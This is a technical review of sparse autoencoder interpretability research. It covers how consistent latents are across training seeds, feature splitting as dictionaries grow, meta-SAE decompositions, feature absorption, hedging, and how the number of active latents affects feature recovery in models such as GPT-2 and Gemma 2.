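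Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Explanations of unstable latents mention "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. For "phrase", the shares are 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5, given only the explanations, sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy. So in this SAE, a researcher who ignored the unstable latents would mostly lose spelling patterns. That is reassuring for most uses, but it doesn't explain why the spelling patterns differ between training runs.

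### Different latents in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to basis ambiguity. Individual unstable latents change from run to run, but the part of the space that they occupy seems to stay the same. The directions that best summarised the decoder vectors of one run's unstable latents summarised those of another run almost as well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one run also worked about equally well on another.

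The unstable latents take up 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the stable latents about 80%, as measured by effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors uses. A randomly chosen subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of any evenly spread set of vectors, so some of the overlap between runs is unavoidable. The classifier is better evidence, because it shows that unstable latents differ from the others in a way that carries over between runs.

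To check whether a shared subspace could produce instability, the team built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

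This experiment had a right answer, because the 20 features were real and Gerasimov and colleagues had chosen each one. They could recover some of the features by taking activations in which exactly one unstable latent fired, correcting for the SAE's error and sorting the results into clusters. The activations therefore contained information that the SAE failed to separate. Turning the axes within the plane can't fully explain the disagreement between runs either. Any two directions less than 45 degrees apart have a similarity above 0.7, so a handful of latents spread around a plane would usually have matches in another run. The unstable latents probably mixed the plane with other directions.

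Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear in another run than isolated ones. This fits poorly with the simplest version of basis ambiguity. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose directions. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE was the best single predictor of whether it would reappear, better than how often it fired. A crowded latent might have matched one in the other run only because many similar latents were nearby, so they checked whether matched latents fired together. The typical correlation between partners was 0.90, while the next closest latent had almost none.

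Stable latents therefore seem to be the same latent in each run, at least in how they fire. The check covers only matched latents, so the unmatched ones could still share a subspace. A subspace of several hundred dimensions has plenty of room for latents to be isolated.

### The price of stability

Some SAE designs are much more stable than others, but they tend to give something up. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several at layer 7 of GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k:

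| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

At about 60 active latents, ReLU with L1 has almost no unstable latents but leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. TopK can match the accuracy of the larger ReLU setting with about a third as many active latents, but is still less stable. JumpReLU reduces explained variance by less than one percentage point and cuts the unstable share by two-thirds, which looks like a good tradeoff.

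The ranking doesn't hold everywhere. On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent, with an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents. Many latents in their ReLU SAEs hardly ever fired, which lowered the average. On the vision model DINOv2, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found ReLU ahead of TopK, by 0.710 to 0.542, but *Beyond SAEs* found the reverse on the same model. Training details evidently matter as much as the choice of design.

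### Ways to make runs agree

To reduce this instability, Fel and colleagues restrict where decoder vectors can point. In their archetypal SAE, each decoder vector must be a weighted average of real activations, or in practice of 32,000 cluster centres that summarise them. On DINOv2, a relaxed version that allows small departures from this rule raised stability from TopK's 0.542 to 0.927, with almost the same reconstruction accuracy. It also did better at a task with a known answer, identifying the objects in artificial collages with 94% accuracy compared with 81%.

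Part of the stability may come from the shared initialization that *Ablating Archetypes* examined, because the published code initializes the dictionary at the cluster centres. Fel and colleagues tested only vision models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text activations, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

Wang and colleagues give the latents a fixed order and train the SAE so that the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on each reconstruct the activation as well as possible. The idea comes from simpler autoencoders without sparsity, where ordinary training finds the right subspace but leaves the axes arbitrary. Ordering determines the axes because the first latent has to capture as much as it can alone. The method worked well on their artificial data, but on Gemma 2 2B its average stability across training runs was lower than that of Matryoshka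 SAEs, and only about the first thousand of its 4,096 latents were more stable. Even when ordering makes the latents stable, the training rule determines which axes are selected, and the model may not use them.

Others combine several runs instead of making one stable. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, average the reconstructions of SAEs trained with different seeds, which is equivalent to joining their dictionaries into one. They also tried training each new SAE on the error left by the earlier ones. They report better reconstruction and stability than a single SAE with the same total number of latents. However, a joined dictionary contains many near-duplicates, and anyone interpreting it has more latents to read.

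Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, but removed the duplicates and kept only the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, and its average autointerp score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. This is the most promising result on text because it avoids most of the trade-off in the table, though it requires training several SAEs first. Some of the chosen latents became less reproducible during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction a little.

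### Should consistency be a standard goal?

Song and colleagues want every SAE tested for agreement between runs because, if latents change with the seed, nobody can replicate a finding about one of them, and researchers have to interpret the dictionary again after every retraining. Researchers also assume that a latent is well defined when they steer a model through it or remove it to erase a concept. Song and colleagues propose reporting the average similarity after one-to-one matching, broken down by how often latents fire. On Pythia 160M, the average rose from 0.514 for the rarest latents to 0.964 for the most frequent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction loss.

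They answer several objections. One is that an SAE is only a practical tool and needn't give a unique result. They reply that a tool is more useful if its parts stay the same across training runs, and that high consistency is achievable. Another is that exploratory work doesn't need consistency. They agree, but argue that claims about safety or causes do need it.

They also treat agreement between runs as a stand-in for accuracy, but the case for this is weaker. In their artificial tests, agreement was a practical lower bound on similarity to the true directions. In Wang and colleagues' data, however, ordinary TopK SAEs were more similar to one another (0.572) than to the true directions (0.479), so the bound did not hold. Reporting consistency would still show which latents depend on the seed.

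### When a concept is a curve

Basis ambiguity would be common if many concepts lay on smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds, as the weekdays lie on a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many do. The team, based mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, found manifolds for days, colours, years and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from one point on a manifold to another, the model's answers also changed gradually, which suggests that the manifolds affect what the model does.

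An SAE could represent a curve with a small, fixed group of latents that spans the space around it, or with a different latent for each stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. The SAEs used many overlapping latents, far more than the dimensions of the surface would require. For calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, firing every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

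They argue that this should lead to instability, because a curve can be cut into patches in many ways and two runs may make different, equally valid cuts. This is a plausible reading of earlier results, but their main experiments show how an SAE covers a surface and don't compare how two seeds cover the same one.

If this argument is right, unstable latents need not be noise, but researchers can no longer claim that each latent is one of the model's own units, at least for concepts of this kind. If another set of latents describes the years equally well, a researcher can't point to a latent for the 1980s and say that the model uses it. Bhalla and colleagues accept this, and say that only the whole group of latents has geometric meaning. Stable latents can have the same problem, since the SAE, rather than the model, might be the reason every run divides a curve in the same places.

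Evidence that the groups themselves reappear across training runs would make the defence convincing. Bhalla and colleagues can find groups without labels by checking which latents tend to fire together or exclude one another. On one SAE, this recovered the colours and temperatures, as well as an unexpected group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They describe the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. Repeating it across seeds would show whether the same small groups return with different latents inside them. The subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found does return, but it has several hundred dimensions, which is far too large for a concept.

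## Does a larger dictionary add features or change them?

An SAE's latents depend on the size of its dictionary as well as on its seed. A small SAE might have one latent that fires on mathematical text, while a larger one trained on the same activations might have separate latents for algebra and geometry instead. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in one dictionary and three latents in its place in a larger one: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

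If concepts form a tree, with algebra and geometry under mathematics, splitting is harmless because a researcher can pick the level of detail that suits the job. But it is a problem for anyone who wants a fixed list of the basic units a model uses. They have to decide whether mathematics is a unit, or algebra, or both, and SAEs of different sizes support different answers.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call a list of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such list), complete (it leaves out no feature needed to explain the model) and atomic (no unit on it divides into smaller ones). Retraining with new seeds tests uniqueness. Leask and colleagues devised one method to test completeness and another to test atomicity.

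### Stitching two dictionaries together

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so it is easy to add a term from another SAE. The method, called SAE stitching, uses two SAEs of different sizes from the same layer:

1. The researchers insert a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one. Its decoder vector, scaled by its own activation, joins the smaller SAE's sum.
2. They measure the reconstruction error again. If it falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If it rises, the smaller SAE already covered that content and the sum now counts it twice. They call this kind a reconstruction latent.
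3. To bring in a reconstruction latent without double counting, they link it to every similar latent in the smaller SAE and swap the whole linked group.

Suppose an activation contains mathematics at strength 2 and the phrase "make sure" at strength 1, in perpendicular directions. A small SAE that has a latent only for mathematics reconstructs (2, 1) as (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a "make sure" latent at strength 1 removes the error. If an algebra latent that points in almost the same direction as the mathematics latent is added at strength 2 instead, the reconstruction becomes roughly (4, 0) and the error rises to about 5.

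Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues classified latents by cosine similarity. On GPT-2 small, they counted a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its decoder vector had a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They also compared two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. A threshold of 0.4 worked better for that pair.

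Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Different starting weights can't explain most of this, because two SAEs of equal size left only 6% of latents unmatched. The larger SAE had 768 more latents than the smallest, and 657 were unmatched, so it seems to have used most of the extra latents for new content and only about 110 for finer versions of what the smaller one had. The threshold for a close match is only a rough guide to which latents add new content. When added one at a time, 628 of the 657 unmatched latents lowered the error, but so did 281 of the other 879.

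One of the novel latents fired on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE had unusually high reconstruction error on the tokens where the latent fired.

A larger dictionary both adds features and changes existing ones. The smaller SAEs are clearly incomplete, but this doesn't show that every SAE is. Error fell with each doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304, and the last doubling reduced it by about 6%. Leask and colleagues didn't test dictionaries with millions of latents, like those the frontier labs have trained.

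### Latents that combine others

Some latents in the larger SAEs were close to several latents in a smaller one. Simple splitting doesn't produce this, because it should give each new latent a single parent. Leask and colleagues suggest that these latents are combinations, and use an example of coloured shapes to explain why an SAE might learn them.

If a model represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE can describe any coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The nine latents add no information, but they are sparser and their L1 penalty is lower. If blue and square are perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, two separate latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" latent incurs a penalty of √2, about 1.41, which is the length of the vector (1,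 1). Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower for the combination.

To look for such combinations in a real SAE, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. Each decoder vector, a list of 768 numbers, was one training example. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and rebuilt each decoder vector from an average of about four of them. After 2,000 passes through the examples, it explained 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors.

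The main example is a latent that fires on mentions of Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rebuilt this latent's decoder vector from six meta-latents: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Their strengths ranged from 0.31 for science to 0.19 for the capital E. If the six directions were perpendicular, the sum of their squared strengths would be the share of the vector's squared length they account for, which is only about 37%. Other decompositions are less tidy. The latent for the Android operating system was split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

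To test whether the meta-latents that make up a latent are interpretable, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write explanations of both latents and meta-latents. They gave it the explanations of one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents evidently carry meaning, but the test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, so a vague reference to science would often be enough to pick out a latent for Einstein.

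### Does a decomposition show that a latent isn't atomic?

The decoder vectors do share components. A meta-SAE is trained to break up any vectors it receives, but a rough calculation suggests that it would do much worse on random ones. By the chance formula used to compare seeds, the best match for a random vector among 2,304 random directions in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.14. That match accounts for 0.14², or 2%, of the vector's squared length, and four such matches account for about 8%. A trained meta-SAE would do better than that even on random vectors, but probably nowhere near 55%.

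Finding shared components doesn't establish which units the model uses. A meta-SAE with 49,152 meta-latents could give every decoder vector its own meta-latent, and the Einstein latent would not be split. The decomposition therefore depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose, which is the same problem they raise about ordinary SAEs. GPT-2 might also have a distinct direction for Einstein that partly aligns with the direction for scientists because the two concepts are related. The geometry would look the same if the SAE had combined several separate features into one latent.

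Interventions on the model can help separate these possibilities. In a small experiment, the same researchers replaced GPT-2's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent, and the model then favoured France, French, Europe and the euro as Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency. Swapping only some of the meta-latents could change the language and currency while leaving Tokyo in Japan and Asia. This is some evidence that the meta-latents have separate effects. However, the researchers searched every combination of meta-latents for edits that worked, and one that could move Tokyo to France stood for words containing "us", which is hard to explain.

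EleutherAI took the meta-SAE result as a sign that SAE features can be somewhat arbitrary. That seems a fair description of the latents, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that Einstein is not a unit for the model. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) accepts that Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary element.

Levinson tried to make latents more atomic by training the SAE and meta-SAE together and penalising the SAE for decoder vectors that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised the average autointerp score from 0.230 to 0.248, but it also increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. The strongest penalty, contrary to its purpose, made latents fire together more.

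The examples also show that latents could become more "atomic" by becoming either more general or more specific. Leask and colleagues split the Einstein latent into parts that are broader than Einstein. In Levinson's SAE, a latent for the word "too" became two narrower ones, for "too hot" and "me too". The narrower latents weren't easier to explain. They scored 0.681 and 0.174, while the original scored 0.727.

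Researchers have also used meta-SAEs to measure how much latents overlap. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance of decoder vectors in the largest BatchTopK SAE and 42% in the largest Matryoshka SAE, so SAE design affects how decomposable the latents are.

### Splitting as a product of the loss

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that the loss causes feature splitting whatever the model does, so splitting is no evidence that models fail to represent broad and narrow concepts side by side. He studied an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and an encoder that always finds the best latent values. At an optimum, no latent can fire only when another particular latent is active. A latent for "ASCII in base64" therefore can't coexist with one that fires on all base64 text,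 even if the model has a feature for each.

In Dorrell's account, the categories get finer as the dictionary grows, until every direction in which the data contain a point has its own latent. As in the blue square example, this happens because one latent aimed straight at an activation always has a smaller L1 penalty than several latents that add up to it. An ever larger SAE would therefore end up as a catalogue of the data, with no natural stopping point before then. The size required is far beyond any real SAE, so the result describes a tendency and doesn't predict what happens at 100,000 latents.

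In a toy experiment, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the number of features can stop growing as the dictionary gets larger. It trained small networks on three tasks of four bits each, which limits how many meaningful features they can have, and then trained SAEs of increasing size on those networks. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off, though at 10 the SAE suppressed the features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept growing at every size tested. Splitting thus depends on the penalty as well as the dictionary size, so comparing sizes at a single penalty can mislead.

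### The case for stable units

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest reply to the idea that there is no fixed list of features. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the features occur in every combination, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, combined latents no longer work. A "blue square" latent, for example, fixes the ratio of blue to square, so it can't reconstruct an activation with blue at 0.3 and square at 0.9. Nine latents can represent the coloured shapes in the earlier example only because each colour and shape always has the same strength.

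If the assumptions hold and the SAE allows enough active latents, a small dictionary should learn the most common features, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by training TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. At the usual threshold of 0.7, about 70% of the decoder vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs.

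That is much more continuity than the usual account of splitting would lead us to expect. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result is little evidence about the remaining 98%. The latents that persisted also tended to be more common, which fits the finding that frequent latents agree best across seeds. A core of common latents could survive every change of size while a long tail still depends on the seed.

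The theory makes a more surprising prediction about splitting. A broad latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once there is room for it alongside the narrower ones. Peng and colleagues looked for the latent that best detected inputs starting with "a", and measured how often it fired on four groups of them:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
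| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, narrower latents had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" inputs. At 131,072, a single latent again covered all of them, alongside the narrower ones. Sparsity partly explains this. The largest SAE had 128 active latents per text, while the one with 2,048 latents had only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, the dip in the broad latent's coverage disappeared. A tight limit on active latents favors merging "starts with a" and "starts with ab" into one latent, while a looser limit leaves room for both.

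This may reconcile the results. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained had about 35 to 44 active latents at every size, and that limit, together with the L1 penalty, may explain their combined latents. Peng and colleagues give a similar explanation for Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They take this to mean that each latent contains a shared San Francisco component. In their own SAEs, the typical similarity between latents for different two-letter beginnings fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, which suggests that the shared component had moved into its own latent.

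The evidence so far comes from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual streams of language models next. Their proof assumes that the number of latents allowed to be active matches the true number. Nobody knows the true number for a real model, although their results tolerated some error in simulations. When one feature occurs only together with a broader one, the theory determines which inputs activate each feature, but not the direction of the narrower one. An Einstein latent, for example, could include more or less of "scientist" and still fire on the same text, so its decoder vector alone isn't enough to establish its parts.

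### Choosing a size

Without a canonical list of features, researchers need some other reason to prefer one dictionary size. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that researchers demand properties such as atomicity and completeness without first saying what the latents are for. Zhang and Wang want to explain a model to people, so they ask for one latent per concept at a stated level of detail. By that standard, a dictionary that is too small misses concepts or mixes them, and one that is too large contains duplicates or latents that never fire. This makes the goal clearer, but someone still has to choose the level of detail.

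Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes on the task at hand, and their tests suggest that a general rule would be hard to find. When they used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, the effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset. Larger dictionaries were generally worse at removing one concept without disturbing others, though performance did not fall with every increase in size.

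## Why does a latent stay silent where its concept is present?

The "starts with a" latent that Peng and colleagues found in their 2,048-latent SAE fired on only 24% of inputs starting with "ab". Someone who looked only at its strongest firings would have given it the same label and missed the gap. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure "feature absorption". A general latent stops firing on some of the inputs it appears to cover, and a more specific latent that fires on those inputs takes over its direction.

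### A test with known answers

To show that a latent has missed its concept, researchers need to know that the concept was in the text and that the model had represented it. The text is easy to check when the concept is a word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters (tartan, T; mirth, M) and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. The model does this well. To check that it had represented the letter, they trained a probe for each letter on the residual stream at the word's token, and ran the tests on words held out of the probe's training. If the probe can detect S in an activation, the activation contains information that an SAE could find.

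They then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In each SAE, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each letter's probe. One or two candidates usually stood out. No SAE matched the probe on F1, a score that combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of correct cases that produce a firing). At low L0, the latents seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and at high L0 the reverse was true.

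One SAE at layer 3 had a latent that looked like a good detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The second latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent normally did, so it added about the same amount of the S direction.

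Chanin and colleagues tested whether this affected the model's output by zeroing latents one at a time and measuring how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered it by more than 6 points, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. After they removed the S direction from the "short" latent's decoder vector, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model's answer depended on the S component of a latent that would normally be labelled "short".

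The gaps also affect attempts to edit the model. The same team turned off the latent for a word's real first letter and turned on the latent for another letter. In the best SAEs this often changed the model's answer, but the effect ranged from a complete change for some words to none for others.

### Why the loss favours the gap

The sparsity penalty is enough to cause this behaviour, even when the SAE has a latent available for every feature. Suppose a parent feature ("starts with S") and a child feature ("short") are perpendicular directions of length 1. The parent occurs alone on 20% of tokens and with the child on 5%, and the child never occurs alone.

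If the SAE has a separate latent for each feature, it reconstructs a token containing both features as (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). The child latent can instead point along (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two features. At strength √2, it reconstructs (1, 1) by itself, so the parent latent can stay off.

| | Share of tokens | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | parent at 1 | parent at 1 |
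| Parent and child | 5% | parent at 1, child at 1 | child at 1.41 |
| Average L0 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average L1 | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both solutions reconstruct every token perfectly, but the one with absorption has the lower penalty, so its loss is lower at any positive λ. An encoder can easily implement absorption. If the parent latent's encoder direction is the parent direction minus the child direction, its activation is 1 − 0 = 1 when the parent is alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are present.

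The "blue square" latents in the earlier example also reduced the sparsity penalty, but they required a bigger dictionary, while absorption needs only the original two latents. Better training may not remove absorption, because the solution with the gap has a lower loss. Two runs with different seeds could therefore agree perfectly and still have the same gap.

Chanin and colleagues saw this in a small SAE with four latents, trained on four known features with the same firing rates as in the table. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature fired only alongside the parent, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

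Absorption can be partial when features vary in strength, as real ones do. In another run, the team let the parent's strength vary. The child latent then supplied a fixed amount of the parent, about 0.78, and the parent latent supplied the rest. When the parent's true strength was 1.00, its latent fired at 0.22. At 0.90 it fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it went silent because the child latent had already supplied enough. The team also found a weaker form of absorption when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, so the hierarchy doesn't have to be strict.

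A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but it can still benefit from absorption, which frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with 12 features and an SAE limited to an average of two active latents per input. The features' firing rates imply that an average of 2.14 are active per input, slightly more than the SAE could represent separately. Absorbing the parent whenever the child is present reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. This suggests that a TopK SAE with more active latents would benefit less from absorption, and Peng and colleagues found that the gaps in "starts with a" disappeared when they allowed more.

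*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word absorption for a related trade, in which an SAE represents apple, banana and pear by one shared fruit direction and loses what distinguishes them. Suppose k children are active, each adding a distinctive part of length α. If these parts are perpendicular, using only the shared direction adds kα² to the squared error, α² for each child, and it saves k − 1 active latents. The two costs are equal at

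λ = α²k / (k − 1)

which is the threshold that the paper derives. With two active children the shared direction becomes cheaper above λ = 2α², and with five above 1.25α². The absorption in the table has no such threshold because it adds no error.

### Two ways to count absorption

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues counted cases like "short":

1. They find the main latents for a letter. There can be more than one because of feature splitting. In one SAE, for example, separate latents covered "L" and "l".
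2. They collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. They estimate the effect of removing each active latent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect beats the runner-up by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
4. They divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

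"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and varied widely between letters. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, which can each take over part of a general one. A lower L0 means fewer latents are active at once, which discourages keeping both the general and the specific latent active.

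This method probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where two latents share the absorption or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect.

The alternative replaces removal with projection. For each active latent, researchers calculate what share of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from that latent:

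share = (latent's contribution · probe direction) / (activation · probe direction)

In the partial absorption example, when the parent is at 1.00, the parent latent's share is 0.22 and the child latent's is 0.78. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite, adapted the original metric to include partial absorption and several absorbing latents. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that measuring each latent's contribution to the probe also allows comparison across layers. But projection doesn't show that the model uses the direction, and researchers have to choose how large a share counts as absorption.

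Both methods need a labelled concept and a good probe. First letters may also be an unusually severe case, since many common words have their own latent that could absorb the letter. The rates may therefore not hold for concepts like deception or legal language.

### When the dictionary is too small

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but shrinking the dictionary causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied SAEs with too few latents to represent every feature. Such an SAE mixes pieces of the missing features into the latents it has, when ideally it would represent some features cleanly and ignore the rest.

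The parent and child from the table show why. An SAE whose only latent points exactly at the parent misses the child on 5% of tokens, which gives an average squared error of 0.050. Turning the latent about 13 degrees towards the child makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the parent is alone but considerably better when both are present. The average error drops to 0.038, the lowest possible with a single direction. The latent now contains about 0.24 units of the child for each unit of the parent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found a ratio of about a quarter in an experiment with these firing rates.

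Hedging can also happen without a hierarchy. When two features tended not to occur together, the single latent included a negative component of the missing feature. Raising the L1 penalty could prevent hedging between some positively correlated features, but it didn't help with hierarchies or negative correlations.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. An old latent that contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The team measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random ones. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much more severe in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, the new latent fired on code that loads CSS style sheets into a web page, and the old latent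 that changed most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in that code.

### When the number of active latents is wrong

An SAE with the right number of latents can still mix features if its L0, the average number of latents active per input, is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features. At 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent mixed features.

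Training favors mixing at low L0 because it lowers reconstruction error. With only five active latents, a dictionary of the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE's mixed latents had 2.73. An SAE that can't activate a latent for every feature present can reduce its error by having each latent include a little of the features that tend to occur with its own. In a smaller test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8 when the true value was 2, and training moved the SAE away from that solution.

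This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs. Researchers often plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each L0. When L0 is too low, that comparison would lead them to reject a perfect dictionary.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder vectors. This similarity should be higher when latents contain pieces of the same features. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of latents performed best on more than 100 classification tasks at about the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

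The evidence for an L0 of 200 is weaker than the evidence that L0 matters. On one Gemma layer, the similarity curve is nearly flat for a long stretch around its minimum, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on the bend where the curve starts to rise. They say the measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope had their best F1 at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer, so the best L0 may depend on the task.

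The three failures differ in ways that matter to someone using a latent:

| | Absorption | Hedging | L0 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity | reconstruction, with too few latents | reconstruction, with too few active latents |
| Features involved | parent and child, at least roughly | any correlated features | any correlated features |
| Does each feature have a latent? | yes | no | it can, but the latents are mixed |
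| Typical symptom | the general latent misses specific cases | latents contain pieces of missing features | latents contain pieces of one another's features |
| Gets worse with | larger dictionaries, lower L0 | smaller dictionaries | lower L0 |

### Latents that disappear when the wording changes

Raising L0 should reduce absorption and mixing, but it can make latents unreliable in another way. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity, which is how often a latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase. The paper credits this measure to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025).

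They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 at three dictionary sizes and three values of k, with three seeds for each combination. Among rare latents, which they defined as active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so selecting SAEs by reconstruction, the usual measure, would have meant choosing those with less sensitive rare latents.

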